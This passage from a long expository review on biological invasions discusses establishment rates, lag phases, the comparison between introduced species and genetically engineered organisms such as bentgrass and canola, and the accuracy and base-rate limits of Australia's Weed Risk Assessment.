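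Garden plants in Hawaii show the same effect within one set of species. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental species grown there, of which 420 had established. Of those 420, a conservation project classed 141 (34%) as weeds, and the state of Hawaii listed 39 (9%) as noxious. A researcher could therefore reject the last step of the tens rule using the project's list or confirm it using the state's.

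### Failures that nobody recorded

All the establishment rates depend on knowing how many introductions failed. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared bird records from those two places with the data in an earlier study. They concluded that unrecorded failures had made the establishment rates too high. Observers had also been more likely to report species that became invasive than species that did not, which inflated the rate at the next step too. Williamson had an interest in defending his own rule, but his critics Jeschke and Pyšek also write that the number of failed introductions is often unknown.

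Missing failures could account for part of the gap between the tens rule and the records, but closing it would take a very large number of them. The reptile records contain 560 successes. If those were 10% of all reptile introductions, there would have been 5,600 introductions, and about 4,400 failures would be missing from the records, or seven for each recorded failure. The ratio is ten to one for amphibians and more than four to one for the 832 bird introductions in the earlier section.

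A gap that size is hard to believe for birds, because many of the people who released them kept records. It is more plausible for reptiles, since an owner who releases a pet lizard has no reason to record it. Ferreira and colleagues found lower establishment rates in Europe and North America, where they presumed the records were better, though even there more than 10% established. Unrecorded failures elsewhere would produce that pattern, but so would a colder climate in Europe and North America.

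The bias should be worse for accidental introductions. A deliberate release often leaves a shipping list, a permit or a newspaper report, even if every animal dies. There is no such record of a beetle that arrives in a crate and dies on the dock, so most accidental arrivals are recorded only if they establish. The National Research Council notes that thousands of foreign plant-eating insects reach the United States every year and few establish. Its estimate that about 10% of introduced insects establish can only be rough, because nobody counts the arrivals.

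Few studies separate deliberate from accidental introductions, but the Czech plant list does. Of the species people released into the wild, 45% established, compared with 17% of those that arrived as contaminants of goods. Botanists probably missed many contaminants that sprouted once and died, so the true gap is likely wider. Deliberate introductions seem to succeed more often, at least among plants, and their measured rates are more reliable.

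### Lag phases

Delay biases the rates in the opposite direction. Many introduced species stay scarce or confined to gardens for decades before they spread, a delay ecologists call the lag phase. A plant may not spread until a pollinator arrives or natural selection fits it to the new climate. A small population may also be held back by an Allee effect, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when there are few of them.

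Some apparent lags are just the early stage of steady exponential growth. If a shrub starts with ten plants and doubles in number every ten years, there are 320 plants after 50 years and more than 10,000 after 100. Hardly anyone would notice the shrub for the first 50 years, although its growth rate never changes.

The ecologist Ingo Kowarik produced the best-known estimates of this lag from the trees and shrubs of Brandenburg. He compared the date when each species appeared on a planting list with the date when botanists recorded it growing wild. The average lag was 170 years for trees and 131 years for shrubs. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* explains that such figures are imprecise because the real date of introduction is sometimes unknown and surveys of wild plants can be published decades apart, so a species may have spread long before anyone recorded it.

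Kowarik's averages also cover only species that eventually spread. A forester can't use them to decide how long to wait before declaring a new tree safe, because most planted tree species may never spread, and a species with a lag of 500 years could not yet appear in a 400-year record.

Lags can be much shorter in other places and for other kinds of plants. *Darwin's naturalization hypothesis does not explain the spread of nonnative weed species*, a study of weeds in Mexico, collects estimates of 24 to 54 years for herbs and grasses, 30 to 50 years for tropical trees and 80 to 350 years for trees in other climates. *Short Lag Times* also reports quick invasions from experimental plantings in Hawaii. Among animals, Austin's rabbits numbered in the thousands within three years.

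The lag between import and establishment makes the success rate look lower than it will eventually be. Suppose that 10% of the plants a country imports eventually establish, each after 100 years. If the country imported 100 species before 1926 and 400 since, ten would have established by 2026. The measured rate would be 2% (10 of 500), but another 40 species would establish later.

Waiting does not correct the figure if imports keep growing. If the total number of imported species doubles every 25 years, then at any time only one in 16 was introduced more than a century ago, and the apparent rate stays at about 0.6% while that growth continues. Actual introductions have also accelerated in some groups. *Biological invasions: a global assessment of geographic distributions, long‐term trends, and data gaps* (2025) reports a finding by Seebens and colleagues that new records of alien birds and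 invertebrates in Europe and Central Asia rose sharply in recent decades.

The effect is visible in Schmidt and Drake's data on Hawaiian plants, because collectors recorded the year they first found many of the species.

| Outcome by 1999 | All 7,866 species | Introduced less than 80 years earlier | Introduced more than 80 years earlier (815 species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 5.3% | 4.4% | 31% |
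| Classed as weeds | 1.8% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Listed as noxious | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |

The last column probably overstates the long-run rate, though Schmidt and Drake suggest it may be the best estimate. Collectors dated fewer than half of the species, and only 45 of the roughly 4,400 undated ones (about 1%) had established. Plants that grow wild may have been more likely to attract a collector. If the undated species were as old, on average, as the dated ones, and if all 45 belonged to the older group, the establishment rate for older species would fall from 31% to about 16%, which is still three times the overall rate.

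Age may not fully explain the difference. Early settlers may have chosen hardier plants than later gardeners did, or grown them in more places. Schmidt and Drake's figures can't separate those effects from the effect of age.

The most harmful introduced plants may start to spread sooner than the rest. Schmidt and Drake measured how often a statistical model would rank a randomly chosen invader above a randomly chosen non-invader. Guessing would score 50%. A model that used only the time since introduction scored 82% for established species and 76% for noxious ones. A model that used seed weight and chromosome number scored 76% for established species and 82% for noxious ones. Time therefore mattered less for the noxious plants, and their biology mattered more. If that holds elsewhere, the lag between introduction and spread causes counts to miss many future garden escapes but a smaller share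 of the serious pests. The evidence is indirect, since Schmidt and Drake did not know when the plants began to spread.

### Rates by group, stage and denominator

The table lists rates from this section and the earlier ones. "Both" means that the source does not separate deliberate from accidental introductions.

| Species counted | Type of introduction | Divided by | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
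| Mammals worldwide | Both | Species introduced | Established | 79% |
| Mammals worldwide | Both | Species introduced | Invasive | 50% |
| Birds worldwide | Mostly deliberate | Introductions | Established | 37% |
| Birds worldwide | Mostly deliberate | Species introduced | Invasive | 17% |
| Fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America | Both | Species introduced | Established and spreading | 25% |
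| Reptiles worldwide | Both | Introductions on record | Established | 47% |
| Insects released against insect pests | Deliberate | Introductions | Established | 33% |
| Agents released against weeds | Deliberate | Agents released | Serious harm to other plants | 0.4–0.8% |
| Pasture plants in northern Australia | Deliberate | Species imported | Listed as weeds | 13% |
| Garden plants in Hawaii | Deliberate | Species grown | Established | 5.3% |
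| Garden plants in Hawaii | Deliberate | Species grown | Listed as noxious | 0.5% |
| Czech plants that escaped from cultivation | Deliberate | Species found in the wild | Established and spreading | 8% |
| Czech plants that arrived in goods | Accidental | Species found in the wild | Established and spreading | 5% |
| Plants, average country | Both | Species established | Harmful | 17% |
| Plants worldwide, IPBES | Both | Species established | Documented harm | 6% |
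| All species worldwide, IPBES | Both | Species established | Documented harm | 9.5% |

The rates in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged, because hardly any two have the same numerator and denominator. To estimate the risk from a new import, a rate per established species must be multiplied by the chance of establishing, which is itself uncertain. For example, combining the 17% for an average country with Hawaii's overall establishment rate of 5.3% implies that about 1% of newly imported garden plants will do harm. Using the 31% establishment rate for older introductions instead gives about 5%.

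The rate for mammals is high however it is counted, so a newly released mammal is likely to establish. Most garden plants introduced to Hawaii had not established there by 1999, even among those introduced more than 80 years earlier. The rates for weed-control agents are among the lowest in the table, but people meant these organisms to spread and usually tested them first. Their rates count only the harm that someone noticed, which is a different kind of failure from the spread of a mammal or a garden shrub.

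## The comparison with genetically engineered organisms, since 1983

In the early 1980s, genetic engineers could move single genes between unrelated species, and some wanted to use the resulting organisms in fields, forests and fisheries. Nobody had released such organisms before, so the biologists who had to judge the risk argued about which older record to use as a guide.

### Superbugs, yoghurt and introduced species

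*The true meaning of 'exotic species' as a model* (Regal 1993) describes three rival comparisons. Regal, an ecologist, helped develop one of them, so the account is not neutral.

In the 1970s, newspapers compared engineered organisms to the Andromeda strain, a deadly microbe from science fiction. Most ecologists thought this naive. The laboratory strains of the time could barely live outside a test tube, and were very unlikely to escape and outcompete everything in nature. Ecologists therefore mostly stayed out of the debate.

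People who wanted to reassure the public compared engineered organisms to maize and yoghurt cultures, which depend on human care. They also pointed out that ordinary sexual reproduction constantly makes new combinations of genes. By the early 1980s, leading biotechnologists and some American health officials favoured deregulating all genetic engineering that did not involve disease organisms, although nobody had tested the comparison systematically.

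Frances Sharples of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the third comparison in a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The study appeared as a laboratory report in 1982 and in a bulletin on recombinant DNA in 1983. Sharples tentatively concluded that the best guide to engineered organisms able to live in the wild was what had happened when people moved species to new places.

Regal reached the same view, and in late 1984 he helped to organise a workshop where ecologists and molecular biologists went through the safety arguments. Many of them concluded that the maize comparison did not cover every engineered organism. Engineering often weakens an organism, but the engineer then breeds from the most vigorous individuals. Maize with a gene for human insulin would still depend on farmers, but a forage grass that was already vigorous might become a nasty weed if someone made it resistant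 to insects and viruses.

### What Regal and Williamson predicted

Regal's forecast covers only organisms not weakened by breeding or engineering. Regal predicts that the vast majority of these will fail to form lasting populations, and that about 90% of those that succeed will be harmless. Most of the rest will cause subtle problems, but a small share could cause "enormous and expensive problems".

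The forecast includes no number for the first or last step, so it can't be used to calculate an overall rate. It is also hard to disprove, because both a long run of harmless releases and a single disaster would fit it. The expectation that most releases would fail rests partly on most of them being small, fairly confined trials. That reason no longer applies once farmers sow a product over large areas, because propagule pressure (the number of organisms released and how often) is then very high.

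Regal thought the risk of a release depended on the organism, so officials should review each proposal separately, even if most releases would be harmless.

The forecast came with warnings that the comparison with introduced species would overstate the risk from weakened organisms such as maize and might understate the risk from vigorous wild organisms with new traits. An engineered native species already suits the local soil and weather and can cope with local diseases, so it should establish more easily than a foreign one. Engineers might also create abilities that no introduced species has had. Regal's example is a highly competitive bacterium that makes enough methane to affect the climate. Such an organism would take great ingenuity and expense to build, so a disaster would more likely come from ignoring good advice than from a laboratory accident. Queensland, for example, ignored Froggatt's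 warning about the cane toad.

There may be no useful record for harmless microbes. Moving them between continents has rarely caused trouble, which could mean that microbial communities resist newcomers. But Regal suggests that wind has already carried microbial spores everywhere. If so, none of these microbes was foreign to the place it was moved to, and their good record isn't evidence about how a new microbe would behave.

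Williamson applied his tens rule to engineered organisms in the same year, using only its last two steps. On that basis, about 1% of the organisms that get into the wild become pests, with his range running from 0.25% to 4%. He expected most engineered organisms to have little ecological effect and a few to do real damage, and thought this justified field trials and monitoring.

Regal and Williamson disagreed about how well anyone could identify the few dangerous organisms. Regal thought ecologists could screen for them. Williamson found that no list of traits usefully predicted weediness across a wide range of plant species, although lists for closely related plants looked more promising. If Williamson was right, reviewing each case before release will miss some pests, so monitoring after release matters more.

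The later counts of introduced species would have made both forecasts more pessimistic. In the tests that Jeschke and Pyšek collected, an average of 6% of introduced plant species did harm, rather than 1%.

### One gene or twenty thousand

Critics objected that an engineered organism is not a new species. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that an introduced species brings 4,000 to more than 20,000 new genes to a habitat, while an engineered organism brings one to ten.

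Regal replied that the number of genes matters less than what they do. If one thing, such as a disease or a shortage of oxygen, limits a population, a single gene that removes that limit could let it grow out of control. The common carp, for instance, may have become a problem in American waters because it can survive on very little oxygen. Biologists disagree about whether a single trait, breeding all year, similarly explains the success of African tilapia in Florida. The paperbark tree, another Florida invader, seems to fit the critics' view better, because it has a set of features that help it survive flood and fire. In 1989 the National Research Council concluded that most invasions involved several traits, but found several plants for which one or a few had been decisive.

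This reply shows that one gene can be enough to turn a harmless plant into a pest, but not how often that would happen. The 10% figures come from whole species, and the share of harmless plants that would become pests after gaining one trait could be much lower. Neither Regal nor Williamson had a count of such cases. Reed canarygrass gives the critics some support, since breeders changed several of its traits without making it grow better in the wetlands it invades.

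Critics also argued that an introduced species has genes that evolved together, whereas an added gene disturbs the ones around it. Regal answered that natural selection will still spread a gene that does the organism more good than harm, and that later generations will adjust to it. If so, a trial in the first year or two could make an engineered organism look weaker than its descendants will be.

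By 1993, regulators had approved several hundred outdoor releases of genetically engineered organisms, and nothing bad had happened. Some scientists took this as proof of safety. Supporters of regulation replied that most of the organisms were domesticated, most of the plots were contained, and the trials were designed to answer commercial questions. There had also been too few releases to rule out a rare disaster. If one release in 1,000 did serious harm, 300 releases would still have a 74% chance of doing none.

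Regulators adopted the cautious position. Andow and Zwahlen (2006), in *Assessing environmental risks of transgenic plants*, report broad agreement by the end of the 1980s that engineered plants needed a case-by-case assessment of the added gene, the plant that received it and the place of release.

### Canola on the roadsides of North Dakota

Canola is an oilseed crop that people domesticated only 300 to 400 years ago, and it still has some wild traits. Farmers can lose up to 30% of the seed during harvest because the pods shatter, and the seed can lie dormant in the soil for up to three years. More than 90% of American canola is genetically engineered to resist one of two herbicides, glyphosate (sold as Roundup) or glufosinate.

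In 2010, Schafer, Ross and colleagues surveyed canola along major roads in North Dakota, where most American canola grows (*The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S.*, 2011). They stopped every five miles, counted the canola plants in a 50-metre strip, and tested one plant wherever they found any. Travers, Bishop and Sagers repeated the survey in 2021 (*Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.*, 2024).

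| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites surveyed | 634 | 623 |
| Sites with canola | 45% | 42% |
| Canola plants counted | 18,960 | 9,884 |
| Tested plants with an engineered gene | 80% | 76% |
| Tested plants resistant to both herbicides | 2 | 3 |

The number of plants fell by almost half, even though the strips in 2021 were twice as wide and farmers were growing about 26% more canola. A severe drought may explain the fall. In 2010 no company sold canola with resistance to both herbicides, so the two plants that had it must have come from crosses in the fields or by the road.

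Control was lost in the sense that the crop spread beyond where farmers sowed it. It is harder to say whether it has also established lasting populations. The plants were densest along trucking routes and near field entrances, which suggests that spilled seed keeps replacing them. The mix of herbicide traits on the roadsides also shifted towards glufosinate resistance, apparently following what farmers planted. But the roadside plants in 2010 flowered about four weeks before those in the fields, so many had probably grown from an earlier year's seed. In 2021 about a quarter of the tested roadside plants had no engineered gene, although all 58 fields that Travers and colleagues checked grew engineered canola. Those plants may descend from older escapes or have lost the gene, and either explanation implies that some canola persists without fresh spills.

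The surveys did not measure ecological harm. The clearest losses from stray engineered crops have been commercial. Travers and colleagues cite an estimate that American producers lost $6.3 billion when food companies and foreign markets rejected contaminated supplies, though roadside canola was not the cause. In 2013 a farmer in eastern Oregon found engineered wheat of a type Monsanto had tested in the state and then abandoned, and Japan and South Korea temporarily stopped buying wheat from the region. These losses depended on what buyers would accept, and would have been much the same if the stray plants had been biologically harmless.

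### The grass that left its trial fields

Creeping bentgrass, a perennial, covers the greens of many golf courses. It has tiny seeds and wind-borne pollen, spreads by runners, and already grows wild across the United States alongside relatives it can breed with. In the 1990s Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto began engineering it to survive the herbicide glyphosate, so that groundskeepers could spray the weeds around it.

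Dozens of field trials went well. In 2002 farmers in central Oregon planted 162 hectares of the modified bentgrass for seed, inside a much larger control area the state had set up to keep the grass away from its seed industry. Two windstorms in August 2003 blew seed out of the area. According to High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*, pollen also fertilised ordinary bentgrass as far as 13 miles away. The weed scientist Carol Mallory-Smith had warned regulators that the plant's biology made escape almost certain, with or without a storm. The US Department of Agriculture later fined Scotts $500,000, the legal maximum.

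The seed fields produced pollen for only one season, but the gene kept passing to other plants. For *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (2017), Zapiola and Mallory-Smith collected seed from wild grasses in the area for four years and sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate. Each year, some survived. The survivors included hybrids with redtop, a related grass, and one hybrid with a more distant relative, rabbitfoot grass. The share of resistant seedlings from ordinary redtop fell from 0.2% in 2003 to 0.004% in 2006, though the area searched changed from year to year.

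In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, Oregon, found the grass growing in thick mats in their irrigation ditches, where it traps sediment and slows the water. It had crossed the Snake River from other seed fields in Idaho. Glyphosate was at first the only herbicide approved for use near water. Control reportedly cost $250,000 a year, and nobody expects to eradicate the grass. It therefore meets all four tests for loss of control: it left confinement, spread, did unintended harm and can't be fully removed.

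The harm has nevertheless been modest. High Country News calls the grass a headache rather than a catastrophe. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* reports that during one spring's spraying, Scotts counted only 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 in Jefferson County, the site of the Oregon seed fields.

In January 2017 the Department of Agriculture stopped regulating the engineered grass. The *Record of Decision* from APHIS, the department's plant and animal inspection service, explains that the agency could regulate an engineered plant only if it was likely to be a "plant pest", a legal category that covers insects, diseases and parasitic plants but not ordinary weeds. The agency accepted that the grass could be harder to control along rivers and in some hayfields, but expected other control methods to be enough. It also thought the gene was unlikely to spread to related plants,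 because the grass was rare and the companies had promised never to sell it. The falling share of resistant redtop seedlings gives this view some support, but the hybrids show that the gene had already spread.

Bentgrass is similar to the vigorous forage grass in Regal's example, and its history supports his warning about small trials. Dozens of such trials revealed no problems, but the grass escaped from the first large planting within about a year.

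### Zebrafish in Brazil and cotton in Mexico

Zebrafish genetically engineered to fluoresce are popular in aquariums. Some escaped from production ponds in Brazil and have established an unintended population in natural waters, according to *Challenges for the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring in the European Union*, a review of how to track engineered organisms after approval. It is unclear how much harm they do to native species.

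Zebrafish come from South Asia, so they are an introduced species in Brazil with or without the extra gene. Many aquarium fish have escaped and established populations elsewhere, as the global count of fish introductions showed. The case is good evidence that an engineered fish can survive in the wild, but weak evidence that engineering helped it do so.

Engineered genes, rather than the crop itself, have also spread past the intended area into wild cotton in Mexico, where the species is native. This is the closest example so far to Regal's worry about native hosts, because the plants that received the genes were already suited to local conditions. The harm to wild cotton is uncertain, but a gene scattered through a wild population would be very hard to remove.

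### How much a mild record proves

In *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* (2013), Keese, Robold and colleagues at Australia's gene technology regulator found no unambiguous evidence that any approved engineered plant had caused marked harm to people or the environment. But they considered the number of assessed plants too small to show whether the assessments worked. The bentgrass is not an exception to their finding, because regulators had not approved it when it escaped.

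Most of the approved plants were crops, and ordinary maize and soybeans rarely become invasive. If engineered versions also stay in the field, that supports the old comparison with domesticated organisms, at least where the engineered organism is itself domesticated. It hardly tests the forecast based on introduced species, because Regal excluded weakened crops from it. Snow, Andow and colleagues (2005) made a similar point for the Ecological Society of America in *Genetically Engineered Organisms and the Environment*. They wrote that commercial experience was recent and limited to a few types of crop, so researchers had yet to study many of the ecological questions.

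The traits were also mild, since resistance to a herbicide helps a plant only where someone sprays that herbicide. *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* describes an experiment that mimicked resistance in ordinary bentgrass and redtop. The plants grew larger and flowered more in the sprayed plots, probably because their neighbours had died. Mallory-Smith worries more about a weedy plant that tolerates drought, salt or heat, which would have an advantage without any help from people.

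Regulation may deserve less credit than it seems to. By 2018 APHIS had received 127 petitions to deregulate engineered plants and refused none, though companies withdrew a few. Roughly 60 other organisms fell outside its authority because their makers had not used genes or tools from plant pests. Even so, the need for approval may have discouraged companies from developing riskier products, and permit conditions kept many trials small. The agency still decides product by product, and in October 2026 it deregulated a marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

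There are also too few products to distinguish between the rival forecasts. If all 127 had got into the wild and each had Williamson's 1% chance of becoming a pest, there would still be a 28% chance of no pests. A 6% rate, like the one for introduced plants, would make that result very unlikely, but nobody had proposed such a rate for maize and soybeans.

The record of engineered crops is also short. Farmers first grew engineered canola commercially in 1995, about 30 years ago, and some introduced herbs and grasses have a longer lag phase than that. OECD's *LMOs and the Environment* (2002) warns that the full effects of an introduction may take decades or even centuries to appear. Crops resown every year over huge areas may reveal problems sooner than a shrub in a few gardens would, but the effects of a gene spreading through wild relatives could be slow to appear.

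The bentgrass and the zebrafish are better tests of the introduced-species model, because both can live without farmers and have established in the wild. Like the mongoose and the cane toad, they don't show how often such organisms escape, because nobody has published a count of the equally vigorous engineered organisms that people kept outdoors without their spreading.

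## Screening species before import, since 1997

In the 1990s, people needed official permission to grow an engineered plant outdoors. Importing an ordinary foreign plant was usually easier, because most governments that restricted imports banned only the species they listed. Australia reversed this rule for plants in 1997, and now keeps out any plant species new to the country until officials have assessed it.

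### Banned lists and approval lists

In the United States, the Lacey Act of 1900 banned imports of mongooses, fruit bats, and two birds that had already arrived, house sparrows and starlings. It also let the government ban imports of other animals that it judged injurious.

A species that nobody has studied can enter freely under a banned list, and if it is harmful, officials usually find out from the damage it does. An approval list keeps the species out until someone has looked into it, which puts the burden of not knowing on the importer.

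*Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith 1999), a thesis that tests the Australian system, describes its three steps. Officials first check the plant's identity and whether it already grows in Australia or is on a list of permitted or prohibited species. If it is new, they score it with a questionnaire called the Weed Risk Assessment. If the score is inconclusive and the importer wants to continue, they may require further study, possibly including a trial after the plant arrives. Once they decide, they add the species to one of the two lists.

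The 1996 New Zealand law on biological control agents also covers other new animals, plants and microbes. Unlike that law, the Australian questionnaire covers risks but not benefits.

The first step of Australia's screening leaves a gap, because plant species already growing in the country can skip the assessment. A similar rule for animals would have let in Thomas Austin's rabbits in 1859, since Australia already had rabbits.

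In 2026 the United States still relies mainly on lists of banned species. The Department of Agriculture has a list of noxious weeds and, since 2011, a second list of suspect plants that nobody may import until the department has assessed them. A plant on neither list can still be imported. Congress spent several years considering bills to require stricter assessment of animals, but they had stalled by 2011, according to PR Newswire's *Economics Study Shows Risk Assessment of Potentially Invasive Animal Species Pays Off*. None appears to have become law since.

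The European Union also uses a banned list, under a regulation passed in 2014. The list now covers 114 species, according to Sun, Everts and colleagues (2026) in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*. They object that such lists tend to include species already known to be harmful and miss the many whose impacts nobody has documented. Lawmakers also exempt some species that people value, such as the rainbow trout.

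### How the Weed Risk Assessment works

Paul Pheloung, an Australian government scientist, developed the questionnaire in the mid-1990s and described it with two colleagues in 1999. Its 49 questions cover domestication, climate, weediness elsewhere, undesirable traits, plant type, reproduction, dispersal and persistence. An assessor can usually answer them from published sources within a day.

Each answer adds or subtracts points, from −3 for a highly domesticated plant to +5 for an aquatic one. Possible totals run from −26 to 60, according to Speek, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment with different estimates for invasiveness*. The total leads to one of three outcomes:

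- 0 or less: accept the plant;
- 1 to 6: evaluate it further;
- more than 6: refuse it.

Assessors can leave questions blank if they answer at least ten, and a blank adds no points.

Pheloung chose the cut-offs by scoring 370 plants already in Australia, which a panel of scientists had classed as serious weeds, minor weeds or harmless. No serious weed scored 0 or less, so the system would have accepted none of them. It would have refused 7% of the harmless plants outright and sent 29% of all the plants for further evaluation. Refusing plants that scored exactly 6 would have cut the share sent for further evaluation to 22%, but raised the share of harmless plants refused to 15%.

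Five questions ask whether the plant has established or become a weed outside its native range, and whether its close relatives are weeds. If the climate is suitable, these answers are worth up to 14 points, twice the score needed for refusal.

The illustrative scores below show how the points add up for kudzu, the vine that American officials promoted in the 1930s. They are for a country with a suitable climate where kudzu does not yet grow. A full assessment would cover more questions.

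| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Has it established outside its native range? | Yes | 2 |
| Is it a weed of gardens or disturbed ground? | Yes | 2 |
| Is it a weed of farming or forestry? | Yes | 4 |
| Is it a weed of natural areas? | Yes | 4 |
| Is it highly domesticated? | No | 0 |
| Does it climb over or smother other plants? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it grow on infertile soil? | Yes | 1 |
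| Do grazing animals find it unpalatable? | No | −1 |
| Is it aquatic? | No | 0 |
| Is it a grass? | No | 0 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it spread vegetatively? | Yes | 1 |
| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it tolerate cutting or fire? | Yes | 1 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

Officials would refuse kudzu, mainly because of its record as a weed, which accounts for 12 of its 17 points. Without that record, it would score 5 and go to further evaluation. An American official using the same questionnaire in 1930, before kudzu was known as a weed, might well have been unsure about it.

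### How accurate it is

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (2008), by Doria Gordon and colleagues, compares tests of the system in New Zealand, Florida, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands, and Hawaii and other Pacific islands. On average, the system refused 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. In some of the tests, researchers put the inconclusive cases through a second, shorter screen. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that this cut the share of inconclusive cases from 27% to 10%.

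Keese and colleagues pooled the counts from the same comparison and got better results. They found that the system refused 326 of 330 major invaders (99%) and accepted 382 of 423 non-invaders (90%). They left out every plant that needed further evaluation, which probably explains most of the difference. An importer can't sell a plant while it awaits further evaluation, even though it hasn't been refused.

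The tests differed in their mix of plants and in how much evidence assessors needed before answering a question. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* used the Florida data to examine such differences and found that they had relatively little effect on overall accuracy.

Accuracy varied between plant families. Smith found that the system accepted none of the harmless grasses or daisies in Pheloung's test set, though the set had few of either. It gave no decision on 85% of the legumes. Grasses and legumes are the main pasture plants, so the system was least helpful for a group that Australians had imported in thousands and that had produced many weeds.

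Speek and colleagues ran a harder test in the Netherlands. They scored 111 foreign plants that had already established there, answering the questions about climate and history as though the plants had not yet arrived. The system would have refused 110 of them. Only 19 of the 111 were on lists of the worst invaders in surrounding regions, so at least 91 of the refused plants were not. The listed plants tended to score higher, and a cut-off of 18 would have best separated them from the rest. But the scores explained less than 5% of the variation in how widespread the plants were.

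The Dutch result suggests that the standard cut-offs are poor at separating harmful plants from harmless ones that can also grow wild. It does not mean that the system refuses nearly everything, because an official at the border would also see many plants that could never establish in the Netherlands, and some of these should be easier to accept.

### Whether tests on known invaders flatter it

Most of these tests used plants whose behaviour was already well known. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) gives reasons why this can make a screening system look better than it is. Researchers often design and test the system with plants from the same group. The assessors may already know which plants are weeds, whereas medical researchers try to keep such information from the people running a test. Researchers may also drop plants they can't find enough information about,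 although officials will have to decide on plants like these.

Some answers in an assessment may describe the plant as it grows where it was introduced. Without the insects and diseases of its native range, an invader can grow larger and set more seed, so an assessor who has read about the invading plants will give the species a higher score than one who has studied it only in its native range. Conversely, some plants classed as harmless may still be in a lag phase, before they begin to spread, so refusing them may count as an error now but later prove correct.

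The questions about past invasions are reasonable, because a plant that has invaded one country is more likely to invade another with a similar climate. The same is true of animals. Bomford (2008), in *Risk assessment models for establishment of exotic vertebrates*, a report on animal imports to Australia and New Zealand, found that establishment elsewhere strongly predicted success in every group of vertebrates it covered.

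Notorious weeds in Australia have often had time to become weeds elsewhere, unlike plants that people have only just begun to trade. Pheloung told assessors to ignore what a plant had done in Australia, which removes the most obvious circularity but not this difference between old weeds and new imports. In the Dutch test, Speek and colleagues used some of the same databases both to answer the questions and to decide which plants were the worst invaders.

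Suppose a system catches 95% of harmful plants that have invaded somewhere before and 50% of those that have not. If 90% of the harmful plants in a test have a history of invasion, the system catches about 90% overall. If only 40% of the harmful plants that importers propose to import have such a history, it catches 68%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so it is unclear how far the published accuracy overstates performance at the border. A fairer test would score each plant using only what botanists had published before it was imported.

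### The base-rate objection

Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Smith compares this to forecasting rain where it rains on 1% of days. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time will wrongly predict rain on about one dry day in ten, and these mistakes will far outnumber the correct predictions of rain. Someone who only mildly dislikes getting wet would do better to ignore the forecast.

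Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune applied this argument to weeds in a 1999 article, and Smith's thesis gives the calculation. Out of 1,000 proposed imports, 20 (2%) would become weeds. If the system is right 85% of the time for both weeds and harmless plants, it refuses 17 of the 20 weeds and 147 of the 980 harmless plants. Only 17 of the 164 refused plants, or about 10%, would have become weeds.

The result depends heavily on the base rate.

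| Share of imports that would become weeds | Weeds refused, per 1,000 imports | Harmless plants refused | Weeds as a share of refused plants | Weeds as a share of accepted plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5.6% | 48 | 142 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 13% | 111 | 131 | 46% | 2.6% |
| 17% | 145 | 125 | 54% | 3.5% |

Smith considers 2% to 5.6% the most likely range for deliberate imports to Australia. The 13% is the share of northern pasture imports that ended up on weed lists. The 17% that Smith quotes is also for pasture plants, but it is a share of those that had established, so it would apply to new imports only if nearly all of them established.

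If *b* is the base rate and *a* is the accuracy for both kinds of plant, the share of refused plants that are weeds is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). That share is more than half only when *a* is greater than 1 − *b*. At a base rate of 2%, the system would need to be more than 98% accurate before most of its refusals were correct.

The 85% is also a best case, as Smith notes. It counts weeds sent for further evaluation as caught. The system accepted only 54% of the harmless plants in Pheloung's test, so if officials kept out every plant it did not accept outright, only about 4% of those excluded would be weeds at a 2% base rate. With the better figures from Keese and colleagues, about one refused plant in six would be a weed.

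Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung (2006), one of whom designed the questionnaire, confirmed that a plant's chance of being a weed, given its score, depends strongly on the base rate of weeds. They corrected for the unusually high share of weeds in the original test (77%) and allowed for uncertainty about the true rate. That uncertainty is large, since among Hawaii's garden plants the weed rate was several times higher for older introductions than overall.

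The objection is correct about the plants that officials refuse. Among the plants they accept, screening at 85% accuracy reduces the share of weeds from 2% to 0.4%. For this reason, Smith accepts that the system is an effective first screen. Whether it is worth having depends on how much Australians lose by going without the 147 harmless plants.

### When refusing harmless plants still pays

At a 2% base rate, refusing the 164 plants keeps out 17 weeds and 147 harmless plants, or about 8.6 harmless plants for each weed. The refusals are therefore worthwhile if an average weed does more than 8.6 times as much harm as an average harmless plant does good. If only 0.5% of imports would become serious weeds, as the list of noxious plants in Hawaii suggests, the ratio rises to 35.

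These ratios may not be hard to exceed. A bad weed can cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year, as kudzu did in the United States. Refusing a garden shrub often costs little, because gardeners can buy another, but refusing a drought-resistant pasture grass could cost much more. The questionnaire has no questions about a plant's usefulness. Peter Williams, who helped to describe the system, considered this a strength because it keeps commercial interests out of the risk score. But he also thought that officials would need a separate analysis of costs and benefits, since some of the plants they refused might be useful.

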